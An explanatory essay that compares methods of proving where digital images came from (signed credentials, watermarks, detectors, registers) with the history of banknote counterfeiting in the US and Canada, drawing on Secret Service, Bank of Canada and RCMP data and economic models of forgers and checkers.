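# What the history of counterfeiting predicts for proving where digital content came from

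## How marks, checks and forgers work against each other

Content authentication means establishing where a photograph, video, recording or text came from and whether anyone has altered it since. It is older than computers. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking research, traces the watermark to papermakers of the early thirteenth century, who added thin wire patterns to their moulds to identify the mill or the quality of the paper. By the eighteenth century, printers of money were using watermarks against counterfeiters. Makers of banknotes, passports and medicines have kept adding and replacing marks since, and their record is some of the best evidence available on which marks still work once somebody has a reason to defeat them.

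Suppose someone receives a photograph of a flooded railway station in a group chat and wants to know whether to believe it. The answer depends partly on the photograph's provenance, the record of where it came from and what happened to it afterwards, and partly on whether the station really flooded this week, as the caption says. A genuine photograph can still mislead, because anyone can repost a picture of an old flood under a new caption. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a file's history and its truthfulness. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of image generators and the risks of fake visual evidence, adds that even after a file passes a check, the event and the caption still need independent corroboration.

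### Four ways to check a photograph

The most elaborate way to show where a file came from is to attach a signed record to it. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The camera or editing program holds the secret key. To sign, it computes a hash, a short number that depends on all the data the signature covers, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a code. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the code came from the matching secret key and that the hash still fits the data. Changing even one bit of the covered data makes the check fail.

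A public key is only a number, so a certificate ties it to an owner such as a camera maker. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate, and a checking tool accepts it only if the issuer is on the tool's trust list. If the matching private key leaks or someone misuses it, the authority can revoke the certificate. Certificates also expire, so signers often add a timestamp from an independent service to show that they signed before the certificate expired.

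The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The records are called Content Credentials. A credential that passes the check shows who vouches for the file and that the protected data have not changed since. It does not show whether the recorded history is true (C2PA, 2025).

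A missing credential shows very little. Signing is voluntary, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as "evidence of provenance when present and silent when absent". A failed check often has an innocent explanation too. The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found credentials on 15 news images in its July 2026 survey, and two of them failed. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) attributes one failure to a change in the file after signing, typically made by a delivery network that recompresses images, and the other to an expired certificate.

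A watermark is embedded in the content itself, in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. It is usually too faint for a person to notice, but a matching tool can read it. Because it is part of the content, it can survive copying that strips a credential. Finding a watermark only suggests that a particular AI generator made the content, because every tool that reads hidden watermarks has some rate of false positives and false negatives, as the US standards institute NIST notes in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). Finding none is even weaker evidence. Srinivasan's *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Brookings Institution, 2024) points out that a developer can build a reader only for its own watermark. The person checking may have used the wrong reader, or someone else may have already removed the watermark.

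Detectors don't rely on marks. A detector is typically a machine-learning model trained on real and AI-made examples to find statistical differences between them. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the image, so it is the natural fallback when the maker wanted to leave no trace. But its result is only an estimate, whether or not it flags the image. A flag means that the image resembles the kinds of AI output it was trained on, so it may miss images from a new generator. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) speculates that accuracy may reach about 95% for known generators and images that nobody has doctored to fool the detector.

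The remaining approach is to look the item up in a register. A pharmacist can compare a pack's serial number with the manufacturer's list. The equivalent for pictures is a fingerprint, a number computed from the image's appearance that stays roughly the same after resizing or mild editing. A match shows that the register holds an entry with this number or look, but not that the item in hand is the registered one, since a counterfeiter can print one valid serial number on a thousand packs. Picture fingerprints also match only approximately, and C2PA recommends that a person review the search results. If the search finds nothing, perhaps nobody registered the item or someone changed it too much to match.

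AI companies could in principle keep a register of everything their models produce. Zhao and colleagues list the obstacles: storage, coordination between companies, the exposure of users' private conversations, and models that people can download and run themselves, whose output no company sees.

In practice people combine these methods. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US agency wrote with its British, Australian and Canadian counterparts, describes backing up credentials with a watermark and a fingerprint. If a platform strips the credential from the flood photograph, either the watermark or the fingerprint can lead a checking tool to a stored copy of the credential.

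### Removing, faking and borrowing a mark

Forgers range from opportunists to state-sponsored operations, but they can attack a mark in only a few ways. Removal means taking a mark off an item that should carry it, as when a student crops the generator's logo out of an AI picture before handing it in. False marking means putting a mark on an item that should not have it, as when a market trader sews a designer's label into an unbranded coat.

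Whether forging a mark or evading it is the bigger threat depends on what the mark stands for. A security thread makes a piece of paper worth money, so counterfeiters try to imitate it and nobody gains by removing it. An AI watermark shows that an image was generated, so a person who wants to pass the image off as a photograph wants the watermark gone. Srinivasan judged evasion the more typical attack on AI marks. But someone can also put a false AI watermark on a genuine and embarrassing photograph, which gives its subject a reason to dismiss it. Banknote printers have mostly fought forged marks, so their experience probably applies better to signed camera pictures than to watermarks on AI output.

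A genuine mark can also end up on a false item, as when a bar refills an empty bottle of expensive whisky with a cheap one. The glass, label and cap are all real. This happens when a forger deceives the issuer or the device, or copies a valid mark whole. Golaszewski and colleagues report a digital case, in which Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III, a camera that signs its pictures, to sign an AI-generated image. Horshack did not need to break the mathematics of the signature, so stronger mathematics would not have helped. The defence has to be a camera that is harder to fool or quick withdrawal of the camera's certificate.

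### What a missing mark means

Coverage is the share of genuine items that carry the mark or, for marks on AI output, the share of AI-made items that carry it. Coverage determines how much anyone can infer from a missing mark.

A central bank controls the printing of all genuine notes and puts security features into every one, so a note without those features is counterfeit, and a shopkeeper can refuse it without further evidence. Coverage of photographs is far from complete. IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly survey of news sites, found a C2PA credential on 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 sites on 1 November 2026, or about 40 images. The survey takes the lead image from each of up to 20 recent articles per site. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), a crawler can hardly tell whether a missing credential was removed or never attached. The difference hardly matters to someone reading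 the news page, because the credential is missing either way.

Even that small figure probably overstates the role of cameras. The signers that IPTC identified in the July survey were OpenAI, IPTC itself, Adobe and Canva, none of which makes cameras.

A missing mark becomes much weaker evidence of fakery as fewer genuine items carry the mark. Suppose there are 100 fake photographs and 100 genuine ones, and no fake carries a credential. If 99% of the genuine pictures carry one, 101 pictures lack it and 100 of those are fake, so a picture without a credential is about 99% likely to be fake. At 50% coverage, 150 pictures lack it, and two-thirds of them are fake. At 0.54% coverage, nearly all 200 pictures lack it, and the chance that an unmarked picture is fake is 50.1%, barely above the 50% chance for any picture in the set.

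Srinivasan notes that a person who downloads an open AI model can sometimes switch off its watermark by deleting a few lines of code. People with something to hide are the most likely to do this, so a missing watermark doesn't prove that a suspicious picture wasn't made by AI.

### How many alarms are right

A check that produces alarms raises a separate problem, which depends on the base rate, the share of checked items that are fake. For example, a check might catch 95% of fakes and wrongly flag 1% of genuine items. Someone might apply it to 100,000 pictures from an ordinary feed, where 1 in 1,000 is fake, and then to 100,000 pictures that investigators already suspect, where 1 in 2 is fake.

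| | 1 in 1,000 is fake | 1 in 2 is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes present | 100 | 50,000 |
| Fakes caught | 95 | 47,500 |
| Genuine items wrongly flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8.7% | 99.0% |
| Fakes among items that pass | about 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 21 |

Both columns use the same check. In the ordinary feed, more than nine alarms in ten are for genuine pictures, because so many of the pictures there are genuine. Among the suspect pictures, an alarm is nearly conclusive evidence of a fake. A pass is much less reassuring than in the ordinary feed, though, since about one in every 21 suspect pictures that pass is fake.

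Improving detectors helps less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues report that detectors' error rates are typically at least one in a thousand. Even if the check wrongly flagged only 0.1% of genuine items, the ordinary feed would still yield about 100 false alarms against 95 correct ones. This is why Srinivasan considered a 1% false-alarm rate too high for spam filtering or schools. A 1-in-20 failure rate was probably also too high for a platform that screens millions of items. The usual remedy is to raise the base rate by checking only items that already seem odd for some other reason, or to follow an alarm with a second, more thorough check.

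### Five questions for every case

The contest between people who mark things and people who forge them is easier to compare across banknotes, malaria medicines and AI videos than the objects themselves, which have little in common. Five questions cover most of what matters in that comparison.

1. What does forging cost? Equipment and skill both count, and so does the cost of the next copy. A counterfeiter of banknotes pays for paper and ink every time, whereas a program that strips a watermark costs almost nothing to run again.

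2. What does checking cost? A cashier can tilt a note in two seconds. Few people will save a picture from a chat, find the right website and upload it there.

3. Who loses when a fake passes? A shopkeeper who accepts a bad note normally bears the loss and so has a reason to look. Someone who forwards a fake photograph usually loses nothing, while the harm falls on the person it depicts or on those who act on it.

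4. How complete is the coverage? A scheme that marks everything turns absence into evidence. A voluntary one may need many years to get there, if it ever does.

5. How fast can the issuer replace a broken mark? A central bank needs years to design and print a new series, and the old notes stay in people's wallets in the meantime. A certificate ought to be much quicker to withdraw.

Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later two checking tools still did not mention the revocation. When Golaszewski and colleagues ran the AI image through them, Adobe's tool reported the signature as valid and Verifieddit reported it as invalid. The C2PA specifications make the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy.

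## US dollars, desktop printers and a state-sponsored forger

The record of forged US dollars is unusually complete because American law requires people to surrender every counterfeit note they find to one agency, the Secret Service. The agency counts a fake as seized if agents confiscate it before anyone spends it, and as passed if it turns up after somebody has accepted it. Only passed notes cost the public money. The record also covers the years when forging dollars went from a skilled trade to something a teenager could do at home. Image generators have made faking photographs easier in roughly the same way.

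### From printing presses to ink-jets

In the early 1990s, about 90% of fake dollars came off lithographic presses, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993). A forger with a press needed training and special equipment, and had to print many notes to earn back the investment. Print runs that large usually left enough leads for the Secret Service to find the source.

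The study's committee worried more about ink-jet printers, even though they accounted for very little of the total. Between October 1992 and June 1993, the Secret Service counted 205 apparently unrelated ink-jet cases, involving 2,283 notes with a face value of about $66,000. More than half the cases involved $20 notes, and in 23 of those only a single note turned up. The committee judged that people using ink-jet printers were a greater threat than professionals, because there would be a great many of them and they would leave no pattern to follow.

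That forecast held up well. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, analysed Secret Service data on about 8.5 million passed and 5.6 million seized counterfeit notes from 1995 to 2004. Among passed $20 fakes, excluding those from Colombia (then a major source), the share made with digital equipment rose from 14% in 1995 to 88% in 1998 and 98% in 2004. For the $100 note, the digital share rose only from 12% to 55%.

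Over the same period, the share of known counterfeit money that agents seized before it reached the public fell from about 90% in 1970–1985 to about 20% in 2000–2007. Yet the amount of counterfeit money passed to the public, relative to genuine money, rose by only about a third between 1990 and the mid-2000s. Something other than the difficulty of printing was still limiting forgers.

### Why anyone checks a banknote

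Quercioli and Smith argue that ordinary people hold forgers back by checking the money they are given. Their model has two groups, forgers and everyone else.

A forger decides how good to make the fakes. Better fakes cost more but fool more people. If a forger prints *x* notes of face value *D*, and a fraction *f* of them gets into circulation, the profit is

*f* × *x* × *D* − cost of quality − expected punishment.

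Everybody else decides how hard to look at a note before accepting it. Looking takes effort, and someone who skips it loses money only if three things happen in a row: they receive a fake, they miss it, and the next person or bank spots it. A careful person therefore tries to minimise

effort + *k* × (1 − *v*) × *d* × *D*,

where *k* is the share of notes that are fake, *v* is the chance of spotting a fake, and *d* is the chance that the next recipient spots it. Because of *d*, checking is contagious. If nobody else looked at notes, a fake would be as good as a real one and there would be no point in looking. Quercioli and Smith call this part of the model the hot potato game, since the loss lands on whoever is holding the fake when somebody finally notices.

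Anyone can become a forger, so people keep entering the trade as long as it pays. More forgers put more fakes into circulation, so people check more carefully and a smaller fraction gets through. People stop entering when the average forger only breaks even.

The solution comes in two stages. The break-even condition and the forger's best choice of quality together determine how good the fakes are and how often people must be catching them. The share of fakes, *k*, then has to be just large enough to make people look that hard:

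*k* = marginal cost of checking ÷ (*d* × *D*).

The marginal cost of checking is the extra effort needed to slightly raise the chance of spotting a fake. If *k* fell below this level, people would check less carefully, forging would become profitable again, and new forgers would push *k* back up.

The figures below come from putting invented numbers into the model to show what this does to notes of different values. Each forger makes two notes and expects a punishment worth 10. The cost of making a fake rises with the square of its quality. The effort of checking rises in proportion to the quality of the fake and with the square of the chance of spotting it. One note in four goes to a bank next, and banks catch 80% of the fakes they receive.

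| Value of the note | Quality of the fakes | Chance that a person spots a fake | Share of notes that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or less | no fakes | no checking | 0% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 13% | 9% |
| 15 | 2.0 | 53% | 24% |
| 100 | 6.2 | 76% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 80% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 63 | 80% | 1.3% |

Real shares are far smaller, but the hump is a general result of the model. Two notes worth 5 bring in at most 10, which only covers the expected punishment, so nobody forges them. At 6, forging makes a small profit, but only if nearly every fake gets through. Very light checking is therefore enough to stop more forgers from entering, and only a few fakes are needed to prompt it.

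At the top of the table, people have so much to lose that they look closely even when fakes are rare. Forgers respond with better fakes, but each improvement costs more than the one before, so quality rises more slowly than the sum at stake. From the note worth 100 to the note worth 10,000, value rises a hundredfold but quality only about tenfold.

### How well the model fits

The US data clearly show the low end of the hump. The usual measure is parts per million (ppm), the number of fakes found in a year per million genuine notes in circulation. From 1990 to 2007, passed fakes averaged 2 ppm for the $1 note, 19 for the $5, 71 for the $10, 72 for the $20, 50 for the $50 and 81 for the $100. No US note in use is valuable enough to show the fall at the high end. For that, Quercioli and Smith point to the €500 note, whose rate was less than a tenth of the €200 note's. This evidence is weaker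 than it looks, because people may have spent their €500 notes less often.

A better test comes from the Federal Reserve Banks, which receive worn and surplus notes from commercial banks. The share of passed fakes that the Federal Reserve Banks discover is highest for the $1 note, even though fake $1 notes are the crudest and should be the easiest to catch earlier. The share falls steadily up to the $50. The obvious explanation is the one in the model, that hardly anyone looks at a $1 note. The share rises again for the $100, probably because some of those fakes are good enough to fool an ordinary bank.

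The model also estimates costs that nobody can observe directly. The break-even condition implies that making and passing a fake $20 costs a forger at most about $9.30, and a fake $100 at most about $35.70. A deputy governor of the Bank of Canada told Quercioli and Smith that the implied street prices were realistic. The estimated marginal cost of checking is no more than about a quarter of a cent, even for a $100 note. If that is right, most of the protection against counterfeiting comes from very small amounts of attention repeated over billions of transactions.

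The model's explanation of the 1990s is less convincing. In the model, cheaper forging lets more fakes through because forgers spend the savings on quality. But many desktop fakes were poor, and some were printed on only one side. It seems more likely that the police seized fewer fakes because home forgers left so little to seize.

### Five kinds of forger

That explanation fits the description of forgers in the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), which divides them into five classes.

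Primitive forgers alter real notes by hand, for example by pasting the numbers from a $100 onto a $10, and they account for almost none of the counterfeiting. Opportunists are typically about 18 years old. They use a home printer, make a few notes when they want them, and spend the notes themselves or through friends. Petty criminals use the same equipment but counterfeit repeatedly, with better paper and ink, and swap tricks online for beating the pens shops use to test paper. Professional criminals often belong to larger groups, print on offset presses, build up stockpiles and sell through criminal networks. State-sponsored forgers can make their own paper and ink and use the same kinds of press as the government they are copying. They may want to damage confidence in the currency as well as make money.

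The Secret Service can usually tell from a counterfeit note how it was made. The committee published the agency's figures for fiscal 2005, which are in millions of dollars.

| Method | Usual forger | Passed in US | Seized in US | Passed abroad | Seized abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink-jet | Opportunist or petty criminal | 29.2 | 5.9 | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Laser printer or copier | Opportunist or petty criminal | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
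| Offset press in the US | Professional | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.07 | 7.2 |
| Offset press abroad | Professional | 21.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Intaglio press abroad | State-sponsored | 1.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Desktop equipment produced 56% of the counterfeit money passed in the US that year. Worldwide, agents seized only 19% of the desktop fakes in these figures before anyone spent them, compared with 38% of foreign offset notes and 79% of notes from American offset presses. A forger who prints a few notes and spends them the same day has no stockpile for police to seize.

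These shares are rough. *Statement of Michael Merritt* (Merritt, 2006), a Secret Service official's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, put seizures for the same year at over $113 million, about three times the table's total.

The committee also listed which security features had some deterrent value against which class of counterfeiter. It concluded that the features then in use did not significantly deter professionals or state-sponsored forgers. The main defence against both was police work, which is effective because they stockpile. The features did help against opportunists, but the committee expected them to become less effective. It thought that amateurs would eventually be able to reproduce anything a scanner can detect in reflected light, and that new features would have to depend on materials and structure instead.

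### Hard to copy or easy to check

A designer with limited space on a note may have to choose between a feature that is hard to copy and one that is easy to check. The 2007 National Research Council committee compared the two with a simple flow model, in which forgers produce fakes, stockpile them and try to spend them. A fake that someone accepts circulates until a person refuses to pass it on or a bank removes it.

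In the committee's example, feature A is easy to copy but easy to check, so it deters only 10% of forgery but stops 90% of attempts to spend a fake. Feature B is hard to copy and hard to check, so it deters 90% of forgery but stops only 10% of attempts to spend a fake. Microprinting too fine for any cashier to look for is one such feature. If a designer adds up the two scores, A and B tie.

Fakes also enter circulation at the same rate with A and B. With A, forgers make 90% of the maximum number of fakes, and 10% of those get through. With B, they make 10% of the maximum, and 90% of those get through. In both cases, the number that gets through is 9% of the maximum.

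A is more effective than B because it takes fakes out of circulation faster. The committee assumed that the holder of a fake tries to spend it about 50 times a year, and that banks remove fakes at a rate of 10 a year. With A, 90% of attempts to spend a fake fail, so fakes leave circulation at a rate of 45 + 10 = 55 a year. With B, only 10% fail, so the rate is 5 + 10 = 15. In the long run, A leaves 0.02 units of counterfeit money in circulation and B leaves 0.06, which makes A about three times as effective.

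The committee ran two more cases in an appendix to the study. A feature that was moderately hard to copy and moderately easy to check left 0.07, slightly more than B. A note that was hard to copy and easy to check left only 0.002.

The committee chose the inputs for illustration and warned against using the model to set policy without proper measurements. The model also assumes that the number of fakes produced doesn't depend on how many get through. In Quercioli and Smith's model it does, so a feature that stops 90% of attempts to spend fakes would drive many forgers out of business, which would make A look even better.

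However, the example assumes that people use feature A, and they do not always have a reason to. Quercioli and Smith's careful receivers all look before they accept a note. Someone who has already accepted one gains nothing by examining it, since finding out that it is fake means handing it over without compensation. The 1993 National Research Council committee noted that this discourages people from inspecting their money.

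Judson (2025), in *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation*, reports that some retailers can detect fakes but tell staff not to challenge customers over them, because a fight in the shop would cost more than the note. This helps explain how crude notes still get through. Nearly 90% of the fake notes of $20 or less that Judson counted for fiscal 2023 were low quality, with little or no attempt to imitate the security features.

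### The supernote

In 1989 a cash handler at the central bank of the Philippines noticed that a $100 note felt wrong. The note was the first known supernote, the Secret Service's name for a family of very good fake $50s and $100s.

Merritt testified in 2006 that the supernote's makers used the same printing methods as the US government. One was intaglio, in which a press forces paper into engraved lines and leaves ink that a finger can feel. The paper closely imitated genuine banknote paper, with coloured fibres, a security thread and a watermark. Many supernotes went unnoticed until they reached a Federal Reserve Bank. Banks and police learned to recognise the notes by small flaws, but the forgers corrected those flaws in new versions.

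Merritt told the senators that people could learn to spot the supernote with minimal training and that some commercially available machines could detect it. Quercioli and Smith's claim that banks cannot detect it therefore seems too strong.

Supernotes were never very common. The Secret Service seized about $50 million worth in more than 16 years, compared with over $380 million in Colombian fakes in the same period. Merritt thought the supernote unlikely to harm the US economy. But after small numbers turned up in Taiwan in 2004 and Peru in 2005, many banks and merchants there refused all $100 notes, including genuine ones. A state that wants to damage a currency may gain more from that reaction than from spending the fakes.

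Merritt said that the Secret Service had made "definitive connections" between the notes and North Korea, and that sources operating from the country were still producing them. In the 1990s, police in Europe and Asia caught North Koreans on official business passing large quantities of the notes, but they all escaped prosecution because of their diplomatic status. North Korea has denied making the notes, and some people outside the US government doubt that it did. The arrests are good evidence that officials distributed supernotes, but they don't show who printed them.

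Since the makers could copy whatever the US put on its notes, the Secret Service concentrated on other ways to stop them. It worked with foreign police to arrest distributors, and in one year it trained about 7,800 bank staff and police officers in 23 countries. In April 2005 Interpol asked the printing industry to stop selling certain supplies and equipment to North Korea. Cutting off suppliers is at least feasible against supernotes, because very few organisations can make them and all of those need specialised presses and ink, but it would not stop people who counterfeit with ink-jet printers.

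### What it costs to stay ahead

Counterfeits are now rarer than they were when desktop forgery took off. Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, estimates that about 1 in 80,000 notes circulating in the US in fiscal 2023 was fake, and at most 1 in 40,000. A US Treasury report using data from 2005 estimated 1 in 10,000. Judson's figures are staff estimates, not official ones, but they draw on both Federal Reserve and Secret Service data.

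The number of fakes in circulation at any one moment isn't comparable with the annual ppm figures. People in the US accepted $102 million in fake notes over the year, or about 30 cents per resident. A typical fake survives for only about a month, so far fewer are in circulation on any given day.

Judson credits the decline at least partly to more secure notes and better public education. The counterfeit rate also depends on the amount of genuine money. The value of fakes passed in a year rose about two and a half times between 2000 and 2023, but the value of genuine notes in circulation more than quadrupled. Demand for cash surged during the pandemic, and if people stored much of that cash at home, the counterfeit rate would have fallen even if notes were no harder to forge.

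The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign*, a page from the agency that prints US money, gives planned issue dates of 2026 for a new $10, 2028 for the $50, 2030 for the $20, 2032 for the $5 and 2034 for the $100, the note that forgers copy most overseas. Officials have been working on this sequence since 2011. A new security feature takes more than a decade of research, followed by years of testing in the note itself, and manufacturers have to prepare more than 10 million machines around the world to accept the new notes. Old $100s will remain valid after the new one is issued, so forgers can go on copying the older design.

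No published budget isolates the cost of the redesign, but several figures reflect it. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing reported a cost of $70.35 per thousand notes in fiscal 2025 and has a target of $106 for 2027. It also plans to pay for 46 new machines. In 2025 the Federal Reserve ordered 4.6 billion notes instead of the 6.8 billion first projected. The bureau explained in its previous budget that equipment had to go offline for retooling and for testing the new series.

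According to the Federal Reserve's *How much does it cost to produce currency and coin?*, the operating budget for US currency in 2025 was $1.04 billion, about ten times what the public lost to fakes in fiscal 2023. The comparison gives a sense of scale, though most of this money would be needed even if nobody forged anything. The US can afford it because the Federal Reserve pays for the security of every note, whoever holds it.

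### When sharing a fake costs nothing

A forger who passes a fake banknote gains its face value, and the person left holding it loses the same amount. But the maker of a fake photograph may gain money, votes or attention even if nobody who forwards it has anything to lose. Quercioli and Smith don't discuss such a case, but their equations can be used to work out what would happen.

Suppose that forgers in the numerical example still gain 100 from each note, but a holder left with a fake loses only 50. Forgers' costs and gains haven't changed, so people still have to catch 76% of fakes to keep more forgers from entering. With half as much to lose, people will check that carefully only if fakes are twice as common, so the share of fakes rises from 12% to 24%. If the loss falls below about 12, people would not check carefully enough even if every note were fake.

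When people lose nothing by accepting a fake, their best choice is not to check at all, however many fakes there are. Forgers then have no reason to pay for quality, and crude fakes spread as well as good ones. Forgers keep entering until something outside the model stops them, such as the police or a shortage of people to fool. Most AI-made pictures cost almost nothing to produce and carry almost no risk of punishment, so neither does much to limit forgers.

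Real people are not quite this indifferent, because some would be embarrassed to share a fake and some are curious. But if they lose very little by being fooled, making a check faster may achieve little, because even five seconds is more than the check is worth to them. The check would have to run automatically, or somebody with more to lose would have to do it. A newspaper that prints a fake photograph has to publish a correction and may lose readers, so its picture editor has much the same reason to look closely as a cashier holding a $100 note.

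## Canada's banknotes after the forgery wave of 2001 to 2004

Many Canadian shops refused $100 notes in 2001 because forgeries were turning up between Windsor and Montréal and cashiers couldn't tell the good fakes from genuine notes. Counterfeiting of all notes in Canada climbed to 470 parts per million in 2004, then fell to 34 by 2011. These figures are reliable because the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal police force, receives every fake note passed in the country.

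### The Windsor notes

The best-known fakes came from Wesley Weber, whose operation in Windsor, Ontario, copied the $100 note from the Birds of Canada series. The fakes had high-quality paper and fluorescent elements, according to *The Canadian Journey* (Moxley, Meubus and Brown, 2007), an account by staff of the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank. They also imitated the note's main defence, a foil patch that shifted from gold to green when tilted, which the Bank had spent 16 years developing.

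The RCMP's *Counterfeit Currency in Canada* (2007) dates the first of Weber's notes to June 2000, in Toronto, about a year before the date the Bank of Canada gives for his operation. About 70,000 of the notes eventually entered circulation, according to the Bank's *Affidavit Regarding the prevalence and impact of counterfeiting in Canada*, a standard statement for use in court. At the peak, there were about four fakes for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes.

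At that rate, a shop that took every $100 note without checking would have lost an average of four cents per note. The rate was probably higher in the region where the fakes clustered. Even so, the reaction was out of proportion to the losses. About 15% of retailers in the Windsor–Toronto–Montréal corridor posted signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, and shops elsewhere followed. As with the supernote in Taiwan and Peru, much of the harm fell on people holding genuine money. Such harm can also last. After a wave of fake $50s in 1973, Canadian retailers were reluctant to take that note for many years.

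### A new note that was easy to copy

Most of the fakes that followed came from ink-jet printers, and the Bank was poorly equipped to respond. It had planned to print its next series, Canadian Journey, on a new material with a layer of plastic between two sheets of paper, but the owner of the technology withdrew its offer in December 1999. The Bank still issued the new $10 note in January 2001, on cotton paper, with three shiny maple leaves improvised to replace the image that the plastic would have carried.

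By 2004 fakes had reached 1,292 ppm for the $10 and 601 ppm for the $20. The overall rate of 470 ppm was nearly six times the average for the US $100 between 1990 and 2007. The Bank of Canada's *Annual Report 2006* gives the number of fakes passed in 2004 as 552,700, with a face value of C$12.9 million. In 1992 the number was 21,200.

### Stripes, training and police

The Bank adopted a new strategy in early 2002, but the better notes took another two years. The first was a $100 note with a metallic stripe. The Bank of Canada (2004) scheduled it for 17 March 2004 and issued it that month. The $20 and $50 followed before the end of the year, and upgraded versions of the $10 and $5 in 2005 and 2006. This time the Bank chose a type of paper that other central banks already used widely.

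A cashier can check the four main features with two movements, tilting the note and holding it up to the light.

| Feature | What to do | What happens on a genuine note |
|---|---|---|
| Metallic stripe | Tilt | Numbers and maple leaves seem to move and change through the colours of the rainbow, and each leaf is split between two colours |
| Watermark | Hold to the light | A small, faint portrait and a number appear |
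| Security thread | Hold to the light, then tilt | A solid line appears, and the dashes visible on the back shift from gold to green |
| See-through number | Hold to the light | Irregular marks on the front and back join into a complete number |

The Bank of Canada's *Secure Paper Money* (2006), a guide for people who train cashiers, recommends checking at least two features, and checking how a feature behaves, "not just its presence". Anyone can glue a strip of shiny foil to paper, and at a glance it may pass for the note's stripe. Numbers that change colour as the note moves are much harder to make, and an ordinary desktop printer can't make them because it produces a fixed image.

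The Bank trained staff in shops, banks and police forces, and began unveiling each note weeks or months before issuing it. It also tried to make checking a customer's money less awkward. *Printed materials*, a catalogue of free supplies for shops, included signs explaining that checks were routine, so that customers would not feel singled out.

The RCMP set up dedicated counterfeiting teams in Montréal, Toronto and Vancouver in 2006. The Bank supplied prosecutors with sentencing precedents and evidence of the harm forgery caused, and it reported that year that the courts had become less lenient.

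Meanwhile, commercial banks helped collect the old notes. By the end of 2006, the new series made up an estimated 87% of notes in active circulation, excluding the $5. Withdrawing the old notes was important because nearly three-quarters of the fakes found between 2004 and 2006 copied older designs. The RCMP observed that cashiers also looked more closely at old notes as they became rarer.

### Did polymer solve the problem?

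In November 2011 the Bank began replacing paper notes with polymer, a thin plastic. Judging by the longer record, polymer's part in ending the forgery wave looks much smaller than people commonly assume. The common view can seem plausible in an account that starts in 2011. *Counterfeit currency* (Schroeder and Scott-Doornink, 2023), for example, describes a large decline since that year.

| Year | Fakes passed | Rate (ppm) |
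|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 552,700 | 470 |
| 2005 | 402,568 | 326 |
| 2006 | 287,088 | 221 |
| 2011 | 52,239 | 34 |
| 2014 | 62,418 | 36 |
| 2016 | 17,494 | 9 |
| 2018 | 33,405 | 16 |
| 2020 | 18,942 | 8 |
| 2024 | 22,478 | 9 |
| 2025 | 42,175 | about 17 |

The rates for 2016 to 2020 are the number of fake notes divided by the number of genuine notes, as given in the Bank of Canada's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian bank notes*. The 2025 count of fakes is provisional and comes from the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency*. The 2025 rate assumes there were about as many genuine notes as in 2024.

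Polymer notes can't have caused most of the fall in counterfeiting from 470 ppm in 2004 to 9 ppm in 2024, because about 95% of it had happened by 2011, when polymer notes were in use for only the last few weeks of the year.

Several things changed at once, so it is harder to say what did cause the fall in counterfeiting. The new police teams came too late to explain the first part of it, when the number of fakes dropped by almost half between 2004 and 2006. But earlier investigations had broken up some large operations, including one in British Columbia that accounted for about a fifth of the value of Canada's fakes in 2004. Some criminals also switched to more profitable card fraud. The RCMP estimated that card fraud had grown to almost C$400 million a year by 2007, about a hundred times the value of counterfeit money, and thought that organised groups were moving into it.

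The best evidence that the new notes helped is the difference between how hobbyists and organised groups responded to them. Hobbyists mostly kept copying the older designs, and their attempts at the striped notes were often poor. Organised groups with better equipment learned to copy the stripe.

Polymer probably did cause a second, much smaller fall in counterfeiting. The rate was still 36 ppm in 2014, and the number of fakes passed then dropped by nearly three-quarters in a single year. Central Banking's *Counterfeiting rate ‘extremely low’ for Canadian polymer notes* reported a rate of only 0.56 ppm for polymer notes when they made up 75% of the notes in circulation. Forgers were evidently still copying paper notes, and this became less useful as paper notes disappeared.

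Forgers later switched to copying the new polymer notes. These copies rose from 37% of the fakes passed in 2016 to 83% in 2020. Some were printed on paper, including novelty notes with Chinese writing on both sides that *Bank of Canada Update* (2020) warned businesses about. People accept such notes because they don't look at them, so these fakes are not evidence that forgers had learned to reproduce polymer notes well.

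The return of the printing press is a more serious development. Offset presses produced only 201 of the roughly 76,000 fakes that people passed or police seized in 2014, but about 111,000 of the 185,000 in 2025. Police seized 77% of the 2025 fakes before anyone spent them, compared with 18% in 2014. This is what one would expect if professionals with stockpiles were replacing amateurs with printers, as in the American figures. Despite the seizures, the number of fakes passed nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025.

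The euro is a useful comparison because its notes are still made of cotton paper. The ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 14 ppm, one of the lowest since the currency began, and describes most of the fakes as easy to detect. Mitchell's *Euro Counterfeits Go into Reverse* gives a rate of 18 ppm for 2024. Canada therefore had about half the euro's rate in 2024 and probably a slightly higher one in 2025.

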